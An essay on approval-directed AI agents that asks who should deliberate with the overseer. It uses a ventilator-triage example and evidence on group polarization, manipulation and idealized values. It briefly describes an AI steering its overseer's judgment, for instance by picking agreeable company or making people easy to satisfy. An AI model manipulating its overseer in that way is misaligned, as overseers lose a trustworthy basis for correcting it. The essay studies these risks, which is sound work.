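# Choosing Who Deliberates with an AI's Overseer

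## An overseer's reflection and the people who join it

An approval-directed agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that chooses each action by predicting how one person, its overseer, would rate that action after thinking about it at length. A goal-directed agent instead chooses the actions it expects to bring about some outcome. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), developed the approval-directed design in the 2010s. His version lets the overseer reflect for longer than a real person would have time to, and with help from others, but it doesn't specify who those others should be. Writers on alignment have said little about that choice, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on small groups, public deliberations about policy, the philosophy of expertise and disagreement, and recent simulations with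 language models.

### Hugh and Arthur

In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital (a website of explanatory writing on alignment), Christiano explains the design through a human, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating r(a), on a scale from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give each possible action a if he considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[r(a)]. Hugh's considered judgment is the rating he would give after a specified process of reflection.

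The scale runs between 0 and 1 because Arthur is usually unsure what Hugh would say. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by letting his ratings reflect the stakes. If he would give 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a crossing that ends in the river and 0.995 to the detour, Arthur takes the detour, because 0.995 is higher than the crossing's expected rating of 0.99. So anyone who influences Hugh's reflection can change what Arthur does by moving a rating slightly, without turning approval into disapproval.

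Hugh does not have to do any of this rating, because Arthur acts on a prediction of what Hugh would say. In the easiest implementation Christiano considers, a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in plain language estimates what Hugh would answer if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good an action was. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected answer. Since the process is hypothetical, its description can easily give Hugh more resources, and Christiano lists "powerful computers, the benefit of hindsight, many assistants, very long time periods". Nobody has to recruit the assistants or schedule their time, so the usual practical constraints mostly don't apply, and they can be chosen for how much their presence would improve the judgment.

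This freedom has limits. Christiano worries that very long thought could alter Hugh's priorities or convince him that he is living in a simulation, and he is more comfortable with a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. Adding a roomful of strangers would depart from those conditions, and Arthur would have to predict the strangers too. In a follow-up, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano prefers to train such an agent on examples of human judgment. People would then have to do the reflecting themselves, at least for the training examples, in a shorter form that might last a week, so Hugh's assistants would have to be real people who are available for that long.

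According to the same essay, to rate an action well enough to guide the AI, Arthur, Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows. If a diamond is in one of two boxes, Hugh has to work out which box is more likely to hold it given Arthur's evidence, but he doesn't have to find out which one does. The people who join him can therefore be useful without being all-knowing, as long as they help him learn what Arthur knows and weigh it.

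Researchers still work with the idea. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which an AI's foresight comes from an overseer's approval of its actions rather than from reinforcement learning over their later consequences. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) keeps Christiano's intuition but rejects the algorithms he proposed for building such agents. Its author points out that no human could inspect the billions or trillions of plans an advanced AI would consider, so a learned substitute has to stand in for Hugh. The substitute's designers would still need to decide whether it should imitate Hugh thinking alone or Hugh after talking with others, and who those others should be.

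### Advisers, co-deliberators and voters

Other people can enter Hugh's reflection in three ways. An adviser gives him information and answers his questions, then leaves him to think. Arthur can also be the adviser, as in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, where Hugh consults Arthur while rating one of Arthur's proposed actions. A co-deliberator reasons with Hugh throughout, offering arguments, listening to his and objecting where they seem weak, but Hugh alone decides the final rating. A voter helps decide the rating, so Arthur predicts the judgment of a group instead of Hugh's.

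Suppose Hugh would rate an action 0.6 and three companions would each rate it 0.2. If the four of them vote by averaging their ratings, the result is 0.3 unless the discussion changes someone's mind. If the three are co-deliberators, which is the case considered here, the result is Hugh's own rating after hearing them, which could be 0.3 if they persuade him and 0.6 if they don't.

Organizers of public deliberations often separate witnesses, who inform the discussion and answer questions, from members, who take part throughout. *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens* (Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes an online deliberation in 2022 about rationing critical care in a pandemic. Eight experts served as witnesses, briefing the members and taking their questions on a training day. A week later, the members, 47 citizens, deliberated for four hours. The organizers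 had kept health workers off the panel so that their greater knowledge would not sway everyone else. This panel had no single overseer. Evidence from panels like it shows what members come to think, which is only indirect evidence of what one person would think after spending hours with them.

### Why add company

A person who reasons alone has nobody to check his biases, and going over the same reasons again may not expose them. Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, asked 111 students to judge true and false news stories on a six-point scale, then reconsider each story either by writing out their own reasons or by talking for six minutes in a group of three. Accuracy on the false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after group discussion. After solitary writing it rose from 3.88 to 4.08, which was not a statistically significant change. Judgments of the true stories did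 not improve, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary. The benefit presumably depends on someone in the group noticing what the others miss. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) points out that when people share a systematic error, combining their judgments reinforces it. If the people who join Hugh share his blind spots, they could make him more confident without improving his judgment.

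Group discussion has mixed results even on puzzles with a correct answer. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, asked Argentinian undergraduates to evaluate syllogisms, a task in which people tend to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. Groups did better than individuals overall, but in the first of the two studies they had no significant advantage on the invalid syllogisms. A larger set of recorded discussions covers the Wason task, in which people must decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. According to Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, discussion improved 63.6 percent of groups and made 17.6 percent worse by the dataset's own scoring. Under a stricter scoring of 100 groups, only 41 improved. Of those 100, 11 agreed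 unanimously on the right answer and 13 on a wrong one, so Hugh should not take a group's agreement as a sign that it is right.

Being in a group can also change people's answers to moral questions, which have no agreed answers to check against. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, participants considered the trolley dilemma, in which sacrificing one person would save several. The share of utilitarian answers, which favor the sacrifice, was 52.9 percent on intuition, 43.7 percent after solitary deliberation and 37.0 percent after group discussion. The effect also seems to depend on who is in the group. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* found that adults were more likely to choose inaction when they decided in groups, while adolescents chose much the same alone or in groups. Those groups decided together, so their members were more like voters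 than co-deliberators. Neither study can show whether the people who changed their answers moved toward better ones.

Four criteria help compare one company with another. Fidelity is the degree to which the considered judgment remains Hugh's own and not the company's. Information means the facts, arguments and perspectives that Hugh would otherwise lack. Legitimacy is the degree to which the people who must live under the judgment accept it, or to which it deserves their acceptance. The last criterion is the risk of group polarization, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned.

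### The last ventilator

The running example is Hugh, an administrator at a hospital that uses an AI, Arthur, to help manage its resources. Arthur proposes a standing rule that when two patients have equal need and equal prospects and only one ventilator is left, the younger patient gets it. Hugh first rates the rule 0.6. He likes that it gives the younger patient a chance at stages of life the older one has already had, but he is uneasy about holding a person's age against them. Whether Arthur adopts the rule depends on how Hugh would rate the alternatives. If he would give a lottery 0.55, Arthur adopts the rule, but a conversation that lowered Hugh's rating of the rule by 0.1 would reverse that decision.

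The proposal is not far-fetched, since many crisis protocols already take account of age, as Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Simulating crisis triage*, which sets out a way to compare eight methods of rationing ventilators. New York State's guidelines, by contrast, use a random process such as a lottery to choose among adults whom clinical evidence cannot separate, though they list young age as a secondary factor, according to *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*. They reject first-come, first-served because it penalizes people with poorer access to care. Better forecasts of survival would not settle the question for Hugh, because his rule applies only to patients with the same prospects.

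There is also no settled public view for him to adopt. In a British survey of 763 people, *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a large majority chose the younger patient in three of four scenarios with equal survival chances and life expectancy. In the fourth, the patients were 72 and 71, and 65 percent preferred to toss a coin. Arthur's rule as it stands would give the ventilator to the 71-year-old, a consequence Hugh could easily overlook on his own.

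People who had time to deliberate reached different conclusions. The Canadian panel's favorite tie-breaker was "life cycle", which gives priority to patients who have lived through fewer of life's stages, with a lottery as a last resort. *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* (Kuylen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports on 22 residents of south-east London who met for four online workshops in 2020. They firmly rejected the "fair innings" principle, which is close to the Canadians' favorite, and most of them held that "a life is a life". They also disliked lotteries. The groups may have differed partly because the Canadians were discussing how to break ties, while the Londoners were discussing the role of age in triage generally. Both groups were also small. Still, Hugh could spend several hours with thoughtful members of the public in one place and hear that his rule is fair, then do the same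 elsewhere and hear that it is discrimination. The Londoners also wanted groups of doctors, not individuals, to make such decisions, to reduce burden and bias. If those doctors decided jointly, they would be voters and Hugh's role would no longer exist.

Hugh's co-deliberators could come from any of five pools:

- Like-minded peers: three administrators from nearby hospitals who already lean toward the rule, as he does.
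- A random sample of the public: a dozen adults whom a lottery selects from the hospital's district, with quotas so that the group resembles the district in age, sex and education.
- Experts: an intensive-care physician, a statistician who studies survival forecasts, and a medical ethicist.
- People with different or opposing views: a geriatrician who sincerely believes that age should never break a tie. A variant replaces her with a colleague who argues her side only because Hugh has asked him to.
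- The people affected: a 78-year-old with chronic lung disease, a young man with the same illness, the daughter of a patient who died in intensive care, and a nurse who would have to apply the rule at the bedside.

The pools overlap, since the geriatrician is also an expert and the lottery might well select the 78-year-old. In each version, Hugh starts at 0.6, the rule is worded the same way, and the rating that counts is the one he would give when the discussion ends.

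## Whether the judgment is still the overseer's own

Suppose an evening's discussion lowers Hugh's rating of the age rule from 0.6 to 0.45, so Arthur switches to the lottery. Arthur may still be following Hugh's judgment, or it may now be following that of the other people in the discussion. To tell which, we need a definition of fidelity, and the simplest one doesn't work.

That definition equates fidelity with closeness to the rating Hugh started with. By that measure, an overseer who refused to reflect would have perfect fidelity, so there would be no reason to ask anyone to reflect, alone or with others. It also counts Hugh's oversights as part of who he is. If the geriatrician points out that his rule favors a 71-year-old over a 72-year-old and he lowers his rating, the new number probably expresses what he cares about better than the old one did. Closeness also can't detect pressure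 that keeps someone from changing a rating. If three colleagues shamed Hugh out of a doubt he was beginning to have, his rating would stay at exactly 0.6.

Other definitions allow Hugh to change his mind. Fidelity could mean that the rating depends more on who the overseer is than on who deliberates with them. It could also mean that Hugh would approve each step of the reflection before taking it, or that he approves of the result afterward.

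### How much of the rating comes from the company

An invented example shows how to measure how much a person's judgment depends on who they deliberate with. Ines, another administrator, cares much more than Hugh about not holding a person's age against them. Ines and Hugh each reflect on the rule twice, starting afresh each time, once with three administrators from nearby hospitals and once with a group that includes the geriatrician. Their final ratings, also invented, are below.

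| Overseer | With the administrators | With the geriatrician's group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Ines | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A change of company moves either overseer by 0.20, while a change of overseer moves the rating by 0.40. Statisticians usually divide up variation by squaring distances from the overall average, which here is 0.40. The two overseers' averages each lie 0.2 from it and the two companies' averages each lie 0.1 from it, which gives squares of 0.04 and 0.01. So the overseer accounts for 80 percent of the variation and the company for 20 percent. (In a real table some of the variation would belong to the combination, for instance if the geriatrician swayed Hugh and left Ines unmoved.)

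Even twenty percent is enough to decide what Arthur does. If Hugh's rating of the lottery stays at 0.55, Arthur adopts the age rule after Hugh's evening with the administrators and the lottery after Hugh's evening with the geriatrician.

The percentage also depends on the choice of the second overseer. Omar thinks much as Hugh does, and would end at 0.65 with the administrators and 0.45 with the geriatrician's group. If he replaces Ines, the company's share rises to 94 percent, although Hugh's two evenings are unchanged. It seems better to ignore other overseers and measure how far Hugh's own rating moves from one company to another, which is 0.20 in the table.

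Some of that movement may come from information. If only the geriatrician's group mentioned the 71-year-old, for example, part of the gap comes from a fact that the administrators could just as easily have supplied. Organizers can remove this part by giving every group the same briefing before the discussion starts. The remaining gap better measures the people's own influence. Even then, Hugh would score perfectly if he ignored everybody, so a high score is valuable only if he also learned something.

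### Approval before and after

Approval in advance is an incomplete safeguard, because Hugh could approve every step and still end up somewhere he would originally have refused to go. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because with 99 percent of his reluctance he would still be a pacifist, and he can give the money to charity. The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has only 95 percent of the original reluctance, so he minds a little less about losing more. If Gandhi is comfortable at each stage with becoming 5 percent more murderous, he eventually becomes a killer.

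Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to set a limit beforehand. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes more. Hugh could similarly decide, before the first meeting, whom he will talk to and for how long. Arthur would then predict Hugh's rating at the end of that schedule, and Hugh could not add a fourth meeting after the third had changed him.

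This leaves the approval to Hugh as he is at the start of the process. If someone tells him that an evening with the geriatrician will lead him to a rating of 0.5, he may refuse simply because he now prefers 0.6. The process would then be judged, once again, by how close its result is to his first rating. He should therefore approve the people and the manner of discussion without knowing what rating they will lead him to.

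Approval afterwards is much weaker evidence. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) points out that a person will tend to endorse the process that gave him his values, because it led him to pursue what he now thinks worth pursuing. Someone brainwashed into devotion to paperclips could sincerely describe the experience as seeing the light. Hugh may be glad that he talked to the administrators if he ends up at 0.70, and just as glad that he talked to the geriatrician if he ends up at 0.50, so his approval can't help anyone choose between the two evenings. His regret would be more informative, because if he wakes up the next morning embarrassed by what he agreed to, something probably went wrong.

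Philosophers of personal autonomy disagree over much the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a family of "coherentist" accounts, on which a person governs herself when her motives fit her own point of view, such as her desires about which desires should move her. On these accounts, it doesn't matter how she came to have that point of view, so an addict with no objection to her addiction counts as autonomous. Other accounts require that she can evaluate her motives and revise them. On these other accounts, someone whose education took away her ability to question her own attitudes is governed by her "programmers". That suggests also checking whether Hugh can still put the case against his new rating and take it seriously. However, according to the same entry, philosophers agree that brainwashing threatens autonomy but have no consensus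 about why.

A workable definition is that Hugh's considered judgment has high fidelity to the degree that, given the same facts, he would have reached much the same rating with any other companions he would have accepted just as willingly before knowing where each would lead him. His rating may then end up far from 0.6, as long as most of the companions he could have accepted would also have led him there.

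### Persuasion and manipulation

The definition concerns where Hugh ends up, so one might still ask whether a particular conversation persuaded or manipulated him. Carlsmith's essay gives reasons to doubt that this question always has an answer. It criticizes the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. Arthur's designers needn't hold that view, since Arthur can follow Hugh's considered judgment whatever makes things valuable. But they have the same difficulty saying which version of Hugh counts as Hugh.

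The argument begins with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its design. Anyone could give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence, then check the slot to confirm that its goal hadn't changed. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, and that their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together and often conflict, though he allows that others may dispute this. If he is right, reflection partly creates a person's settled values instead of uncovering them. No one could then fully carry out an instruction to improve Hugh's reasoning without changing his values, because he would have no finished set of values to preserve.

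One could still judge a process of reflection by its results if there were a correct answer to compare them with. The best judge of the time, for example, is the person whose answers match the actual time. On the view Carlsmith is examining, values have no independent truth of this kind. A moral realist believes they do, but in practice he is not much better off, since he would already have to know the right answer about ventilators to check Hugh's company against it.

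The standard would then have to come from somewhere else, and Carlsmith considers three sources. The first is a process that is best for everybody, whatever their attitudes. The strongest candidate is giving the person full information, but someone who learns the same things in a different order may end up with different values, and Hugh can't determine from facts alone how to weigh a young patient's missed stages of life against an old patient's claim to equal treatment. The second is the person's actual attitudes toward reflection, but these may be as confused or mistaken as the person's other attitudes. The third is the attitudes the person would have after idealization, which is circular because it doesn't specify which idealization. Carlsmith concludes that no process has privileged authority over what a person values unless the person decides to give it that authority. When two processes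 leave Hugh with the same facts and different values, there may be no independent standard for calling one change insight and the other manipulation.

His example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. Perhaps the book is a kind of brainwashing, or perhaps it shows a way of life that really is more compelling. The altruist already knows that he would find the egoist's life more compelling after reading it, but that doesn't settle whether he should read it. A co-deliberator can change an overseer's judgment in the same way. Suppose the daughter of the patient who died in intensive care tells Hugh about her father's last days, truthfully and at length, and his rating of the age rule falls to 0.4. He says that he finally understands what the rule means for an older patient's family,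 but that morning he might have worried that he would be carried away.

One test is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If a fiery speaker could have convinced his audience of anything, that counts against his influence. Arthur could apply this test to Hugh by predicting how he would respond if the same three administrators, just as friendly and confident, argued against the age rule. If they would have moved Hugh down to 0.5 as easily as they moved him up to 0.7, he was responding to them and hardly at all to their reasons. Real administrators could only pretend to oppose the rule, so the test works better for predicted conversations than for actual ones.

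Carlsmith points out several limits to the test. People become attached to whatever hometown and family they happen to have, and few would call that manipulation. Hugh might likewise give extra weight to a nurse's opinion because he has worked beside her for years, and this doesn't obviously corrupt his judgment. Another common reason to distrust such influence is that a speaker who could convince people of anything is a poor guide to the truth. That matters only where there is a truth to find, so the reason doesn't apply on the view Carlsmith is examining. It still helps in choosing Hugh's company, because many of the claims he hears will be factual. He would accept almost any survival forecast from a physician he trusts, which is reasonable if her forecasts are usually accurate, but he has no comparable way to check her view that the young should go first.

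The most serious limit is that some manipulation works because of its content. Someone who wanted Hugh to reject the rule could search through a thousand true stories for the one that would affect him most. That story would pass the test, since a different story would not have worked as well. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a paper for a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy, Nora Ammann argues that people's values are malleable and that only some changes in them are legitimate. She proposes judging legitimacy by whether the person controls the process, including whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. A man who suspects he is missing something in jazz and keeps going to concerts until he loves it has that control, while a woman who comes to love jazz because a cult drugs and pressures her does not. By this standard, Hugh should at least be able to end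 a conversation or ask for different company. That would protect him from a bully, but probably not from a well-chosen story he didn't want to interrupt.

A different defense relies on the fact that someone has to choose. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is mainly about getting an AI to answer honestly about what it knows. An appendix describes a person who watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer designed to spread a love of paperclips. Five years later he decides to devote himself to making them, and he can find nothing wrong with his reasoning. But he could have seen any of many other advertisements instead, and beforehand he would not have cared which. Nearly all the versions of him who saw a different one think the paperclip project is a bad idea. He can distrust the version who disagrees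 with them without knowing how the manipulation worked, or even that there was any.

The same comparison would show whether Hugh's judgment meets the definition of fidelity above. Arthur could predict Hugh's rating after an evening with each of twenty groups that Hugh would have been equally content to meet. If the predicted rating is between 0.45 and 0.55 for nineteen of the groups and 0.9 for the other, the 0.9 is probably due more to that group than to Hugh.

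Outliers are sometimes right, however, and the ARC report gives a counterexample. Suppose that people who breathe slightly altered air very slowly lose their minds. The normal atmosphere is then exceptional among all the possible ones, and siding with the majority would favor the insane conclusions. The report keeps a presumption in favor of the average but lets arguments override it, such as the argument that one situation is closest to the conditions in which people are used to reasoning. In Hugh's case, the outlying group might be the only one in which somebody noticed the 71-year-old. If what that group told Hugh was a fact, Arthur could add it to the briefing for the other nineteen groups and predict their evenings again. If the gap closes, the group had informed Hugh. If it stays open, the explanation is more likely to lie in the people or in their way of arguing, which still doesn't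 prove that they were wrong. ARC calls the approach its best guess and expects many complications in making it precise. Using real people would also be very expensive and would require twenty copies of Hugh.

### A chain of delegates

The comparison of possible selves is part of a larger proposal in the same report, about how an AI could serve people who cannot yet judge the distant consequences of its actions. The report suggests that they can still judge whom they would trust to judge a little later. The AI considers many possible futures, each containing people to whom a person could delegate, usually versions of himself from the following day. He asks the AI what happened to these people and picks his favorite, H1. The questions are deliberately local. For example, he has a reason to prefer a version of himself who has eaten over one who has missed a meal. H1 then picks H2 in the same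 way, H2 picks H3, and so on for a long time. The AI chooses its action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

Someone who is about to die, or who thinks somebody else would decide more wisely, may delegate to another human or even a machine instead of a version of themselves. If Hugh did this, the delegate would replace him as the judge, so every delegate in the chain has to be a version of Hugh for the result to be his considered judgment.

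With that restriction, the chain lets Hugh choose his company one step at a time instead of deciding at the start who should join him for the whole of his reflection. He compares the Hugh who has spent one evening with the geriatrician, the Hugh who has spent it with the administrators and the Hugh who stayed at home, and picks the one he would most trust to continue. That Hugh makes the next choice, knowing more about the subject and about who is worth listening to. He may have learned from the geriatrician, for example, that he ought to meet someone with chronic lung disease, which would not have occurred to him before.

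Each handover can also introduce a small error. Suppose every evening shifts Hugh's rating by 0.02 for no good reason. If the direction is random, the shifts mostly cancel, and after sixteen evenings he is typically about 0.08 from where he would otherwise have been. If they all go the same way, he is off by 0.32. Shifts in one direction are quite likely, because a person who slightly prefers agreeable company will choose it every time, and each choice may strengthen the preference. Alexander's Gandhi went wrong in the same way. None of the sixteen Hughs would notice anything unusual about his own evening.

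ARC acknowledges that small errors could take the process off course. It replies that everyone already depends on such a "bucket brigade", since people's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow, and that they can be as cautious in the chain as in ordinary life. This is a fair reply if the alternative is to let a person change over many years without the AI. It is less convincing for Hugh, whose alternative is Christiano's few hours at a desk, with hardly any handovers. In ordinary life, people also have friends who remember what they used to think. Hugh could add a similar check by having the original Hugh review the chain every few links, or by running several chains from the same starting point and seeing whether they end close together.

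Arthur should not pick the delegates or Hugh's company. The ARC report warns that an AI might find it easier to make future people easily satisfied than to get them what they want. As a safeguard, it has people in one possible future evaluate a different one, so that an AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants of a world easy to please. The equivalent here would be for Hugh's company to be chosen without regard to the action under review. Otherwise Arthur could raise the expected rating of the age rule by predicting an evening with people who like it. An answer in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, an online discussion of the report, makes a similar point about reflection in general, saying that people should decide when and how AI takes part in working out what they value, rather than being rushed into it by pressure to deploy AI quickly.

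### Who chooses the choosers

If Arthur may not choose, Hugh is the obvious person to do it, but that is circular. Hugh is reflecting because his present view of the age rule might be mistaken, and that view affects whom he finds sensible. At 0.6, he may well consider the three administrators level-headed and the geriatrician an activist, so the company he picks will reflect the opinion it should be testing. A wiser Hugh would choose better, but Hugh can only become wiser by reflecting, perhaps in company, and someone has to choose that company too. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure. Adding more supervisors doesn't help, because even if ten copies of a person check each step of his reasoning for a thousand years, he can still ask why it wasn't a hundred copies.

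Theories of autonomy that rely on a person's desires about her own desires face the same regress, because one can ask whether she endorses those desires too. According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Harry Frankfurt, the best-known defender of such a theory, answered first that a "decisive commitment" ends the series and later that "satisfaction" does, by which he meant an absence of restlessness or resistance. On the later view, Hugh could stop asking who should choose his company once he felt no unease about the choice, but people tend to feel little unease about company that agrees with them. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts structural theories like Frankfurt's, in which autonomy depends on how a person's attitudes fit together, with procedural ones, in which it depends on how she came to have them, and finds difficulties in both. A procedural theory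 would let Hugh's choice stand if he made it free of distorting influences, but someone then has to say which influences distort.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano replied more practically that people needn't find the ideal process at the outset. They can take small steps, deciding after each one whether they endorse the next, and begin with the improvements that are easiest to recognize. For Hugh these might be a good night's sleep, an accurate briefing and the removal of anyone who lies to him. He can see that these are improvements whatever he thinks about age, and each leaves him better able to choose the next. Carlsmith finds this reasonable as a guide, though not as a definition of what is good. Christiano expects it to stop helping once the obvious problems are fixed, and he thinks even the simple steps involve value judgments. He adds that within a group, early steps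 can alter the balance of power. If the administrators arrive first and help Hugh decide who else to invite, they will still have influence after they leave.

Only some of Hugh's views are in doubt at any one time, which may also help. He is unsure about the age rule, but he can be fairly sure that he wants companions who answer questions directly, admit mistakes and know something about intensive care. He could state these requirements without considering anyone's opinion of the rule. His choice would then depend much less on the opinion under test, although some circularity would remain, because whether an answer seems direct to a person can depend on whether he likes it.

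Another reply is to accept some indeterminacy. Carlsmith suggests that the many possible idealized versions of a person might converge, or may at least agree on a great deal. He doubts that any plausible version of himself would devote its resources to eating bricks. Depending on who deliberates with him, Hugh may end the evening anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7 on the age rule, but in any company he would presumably still reject a rule that gave the last ventilator to the hospital's largest donor. For a question like that, it hardly matters who chooses his company. The regress matters in close cases such as the age rule, which could end up above or below the lottery's 0.55.

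For close cases, Hugh could give up part of the choice. He would decide which companions he could accept, on grounds unrelated to the rule, and a lottery or another person would pick from among them. If another person picks, her views affect the choice, so the regress continues, but her errors are less likely to be the same as Hugh's. Hugh would still control the pool, and if he excludes everyone who makes him uncomfortable, a random draw from the rest will do little to test his opinion.

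## Like-minded peers and the risk of polarization

An overseer who can choose whom he deliberates with will probably choose people who think much as he does. For Hugh, that means the three administrators, who already lean toward the age rule. They would be pleasant to talk to, but there is also a serious argument for choosing them.

### Why peers might be the best critics

Suppose one of the administrators cares as much as Hugh does about the stages of life a young patient has yet to live, and is just as uneasy about holding people's age against them. Because they share these values, if she tells him that the rule is a mistake, she must either know a fact that he doesn't or have noticed him applying his values inconsistently, for example by letting a single year decide between a 71-year-old and a 72-year-old. Hugh would welcome either correction. An objection from the geriatrician is harder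 to interpret, because she may have found an error or may hold a different view of old age. If she persuades him, he may not be able to tell which it was.

Peers should also do well on fidelity. If Hugh would end at about 0.7 after an evening with any three administrators who think as he does, his rating hardly depends on which three he meets. But twenty groups that lean the same way can all push him in that direction, and comparing them won't reveal it. The comparison would have to include people who disagree with him, and an overseer who prefers peers may be less willing to accept them.

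The argument for peers also assumes that they share Hugh's values, whereas these three administrators were selected by their opinion of the rule. People who share values often share opinions, but most of the relevant experiments sorted people by opinion, and many found that agreement made the participants more extreme.

### What group polarization is

In group polarization, discussion moves people further in the direction they already leaned. *Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) describes it as one of the most robust patterns found in deliberating groups, and Chicago Booth's *Polarization* counts hundreds of studies of it in more than a dozen countries.

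The first evidence of polarization concerned risk. In 1961 James Stoner asked graduate students of industrial management how much risk they would accept in various situations, and twelve of his thirteen groups accepted more after discussion. Psychologists concluded at first that groups like risk. But *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) recounts that Taiwanese groups became more cautious on many of the same questions. Both results fit the explanation that each group had moved further toward whatever its members already favored.

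Group polarization happens inside a single group, whose members usually end up closer together. The term is a little misleading, as Sunstein admits, because it suggests two camps moving apart. Suppose Hugh and the three administrators start with ratings of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, an average of 0.625. After discussion they are at 0.68, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74, an average of 0.71. The spread has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.06, and the whole group has moved up. If they had only been conforming to one another, they would have gathered around 0.625. Two camps move apart when a second group, which leans toward the lottery, shifts the opposite way.

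"Extreme" here means only farther along the scale than where the group began. A group that becomes more certain that smoking causes cancer has also polarized, so the shift alone doesn't show that anything went wrong.

Sunstein also distinguishes a choice shift, which is a change in the group's joint decision, from a change in each member's private view. Experimenters often lump the two together, and they usually occur together, but not always. The change in private views is the one that matters here, because Arthur follows Hugh's rating and not the group's.

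In Hugh's case, polarization might not change Arthur's action at first, since the age rule already beats the lottery. But it makes the decision harder to correct. Once Hugh's rating has risen to 0.70, an objection that lowers it by 0.1 no longer switches Arthur to the lottery.

### Two mechanisms

One explanation is social comparison. People want to look good to others and to themselves, but they don't know which position will achieve this until they hear where everyone else stands. An administrator who thinks of himself as unusually willing to make hard choices may discover that his colleagues are just as willing, and take a firmer line to stay ahead of them. In some of the experiments on risk, people who learned one another's positions without any discussion still shifted, by about half as much as people who talked. Even this doesn't isolate the wish to look good, because the support of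 three sensible colleagues is also some evidence for a rule.

Other people's opinions can strongly affect how people answer political questions. In an experiment that Glaeser and Sunstein cite, 19 percent of people who answered alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Among those who first learned that four others agreed, 58 percent did too, even though they heard no reasons for that view. This is conformity, in which people move toward the group's position, rather than polarization, in which the group moves past where it started.

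The second explanation is that the group has a one-sided stock of arguments. Suppose Hugh and the three administrators each know three arguments for the age rule and the same one against it. Some of the supporting arguments overlap, so the group has seven different ones in total. When they pool what they know, Hugh goes from knowing three arguments for the rule and one against it to knowing seven for and one against. Nobody has lied to him or pressured him. He would be right to become more confident if those eight arguments were a fair sample of what there is to say. But if other people joined and raised five new objections, the count would be seven to six, and most of the apparent case for greater confidence would disappear.

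Counting arguments is crude, since one good objection can outweigh seven weak reasons, but it shows why peers can provide plenty of information and still mislead. They tell Hugh things he didn't know, but they unintentionally select things that support the opinion that brought the group together.

Sunstein mentions a third possibility that is more favorable to peers. People who make a judgment alone may state it cautiously for fear of seeming extreme, then say what they really think once others agree with them. If Hugh thought 0.70 but said 0.60 out of caution, the administrators brought his rating closer to his real opinion. Sunstein knew of no direct test of this idea. Hugh could test it roughly by writing down, before anyone else speaks, his rating and how much he is holding back.

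### When the same evidence counts four times

Pooling can also go wrong when the group has less evidence than it appears to have. Glaeser and Sunstein model this with people who are estimating an unknown quantity. In Hugh's case, the quantity could be how much better the age rule would work than the lottery, with 0 meaning no difference. Everyone starts from a presumption of 0 and also has some evidence of their own, called a signal. Each person weights the two by their precision, which is one divided by the variance and measures how reliable they are.

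Suppose the presumption has a precision of 4 and each signal has a precision of 1. A person with a signal of S then estimates S/(4 + 1), so three people with signals of 0, 1 and 2 separately estimate 0, 0.2 and 0.4. If they share their signals and the signals are independent, they should all estimate (0 + 1 + 2)/(4 + 3), or about 0.43. Everyone is now more extreme than the most extreme person was before they talked. They have all reasoned correctly, because three independent pieces of evidence justify moving further from the presumption than one does.

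The trouble comes when the evidence isn't independent. Suppose the four administrators, counting Hugh, all heard the same talk at a conference, and each came away with a signal of 1. Each estimates 0.2 before they meet. Since they have only one piece of evidence between them, they should still estimate 0.2 afterward. But if each treats the others' reports as new, they arrive at (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/(4 + 4), or 0.5. Glaeser and Sunstein call people who do this "Credulous Bayesians". (A Bayesian updates beliefs by the rules of probability, and these people apply the rules to evidence they have miscounted.)

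The same assumptions give the average squared error of the group's estimate. The second column is for the case where two of the four went to a different talk, whose errors were unrelated to the first talk's.

| How the group treats shared evidence | All four heard one talk | Two heard each of two talks |
|---|---|---|
| Counts each talk once | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Counts every report as new | 0.31 | 0.19 |

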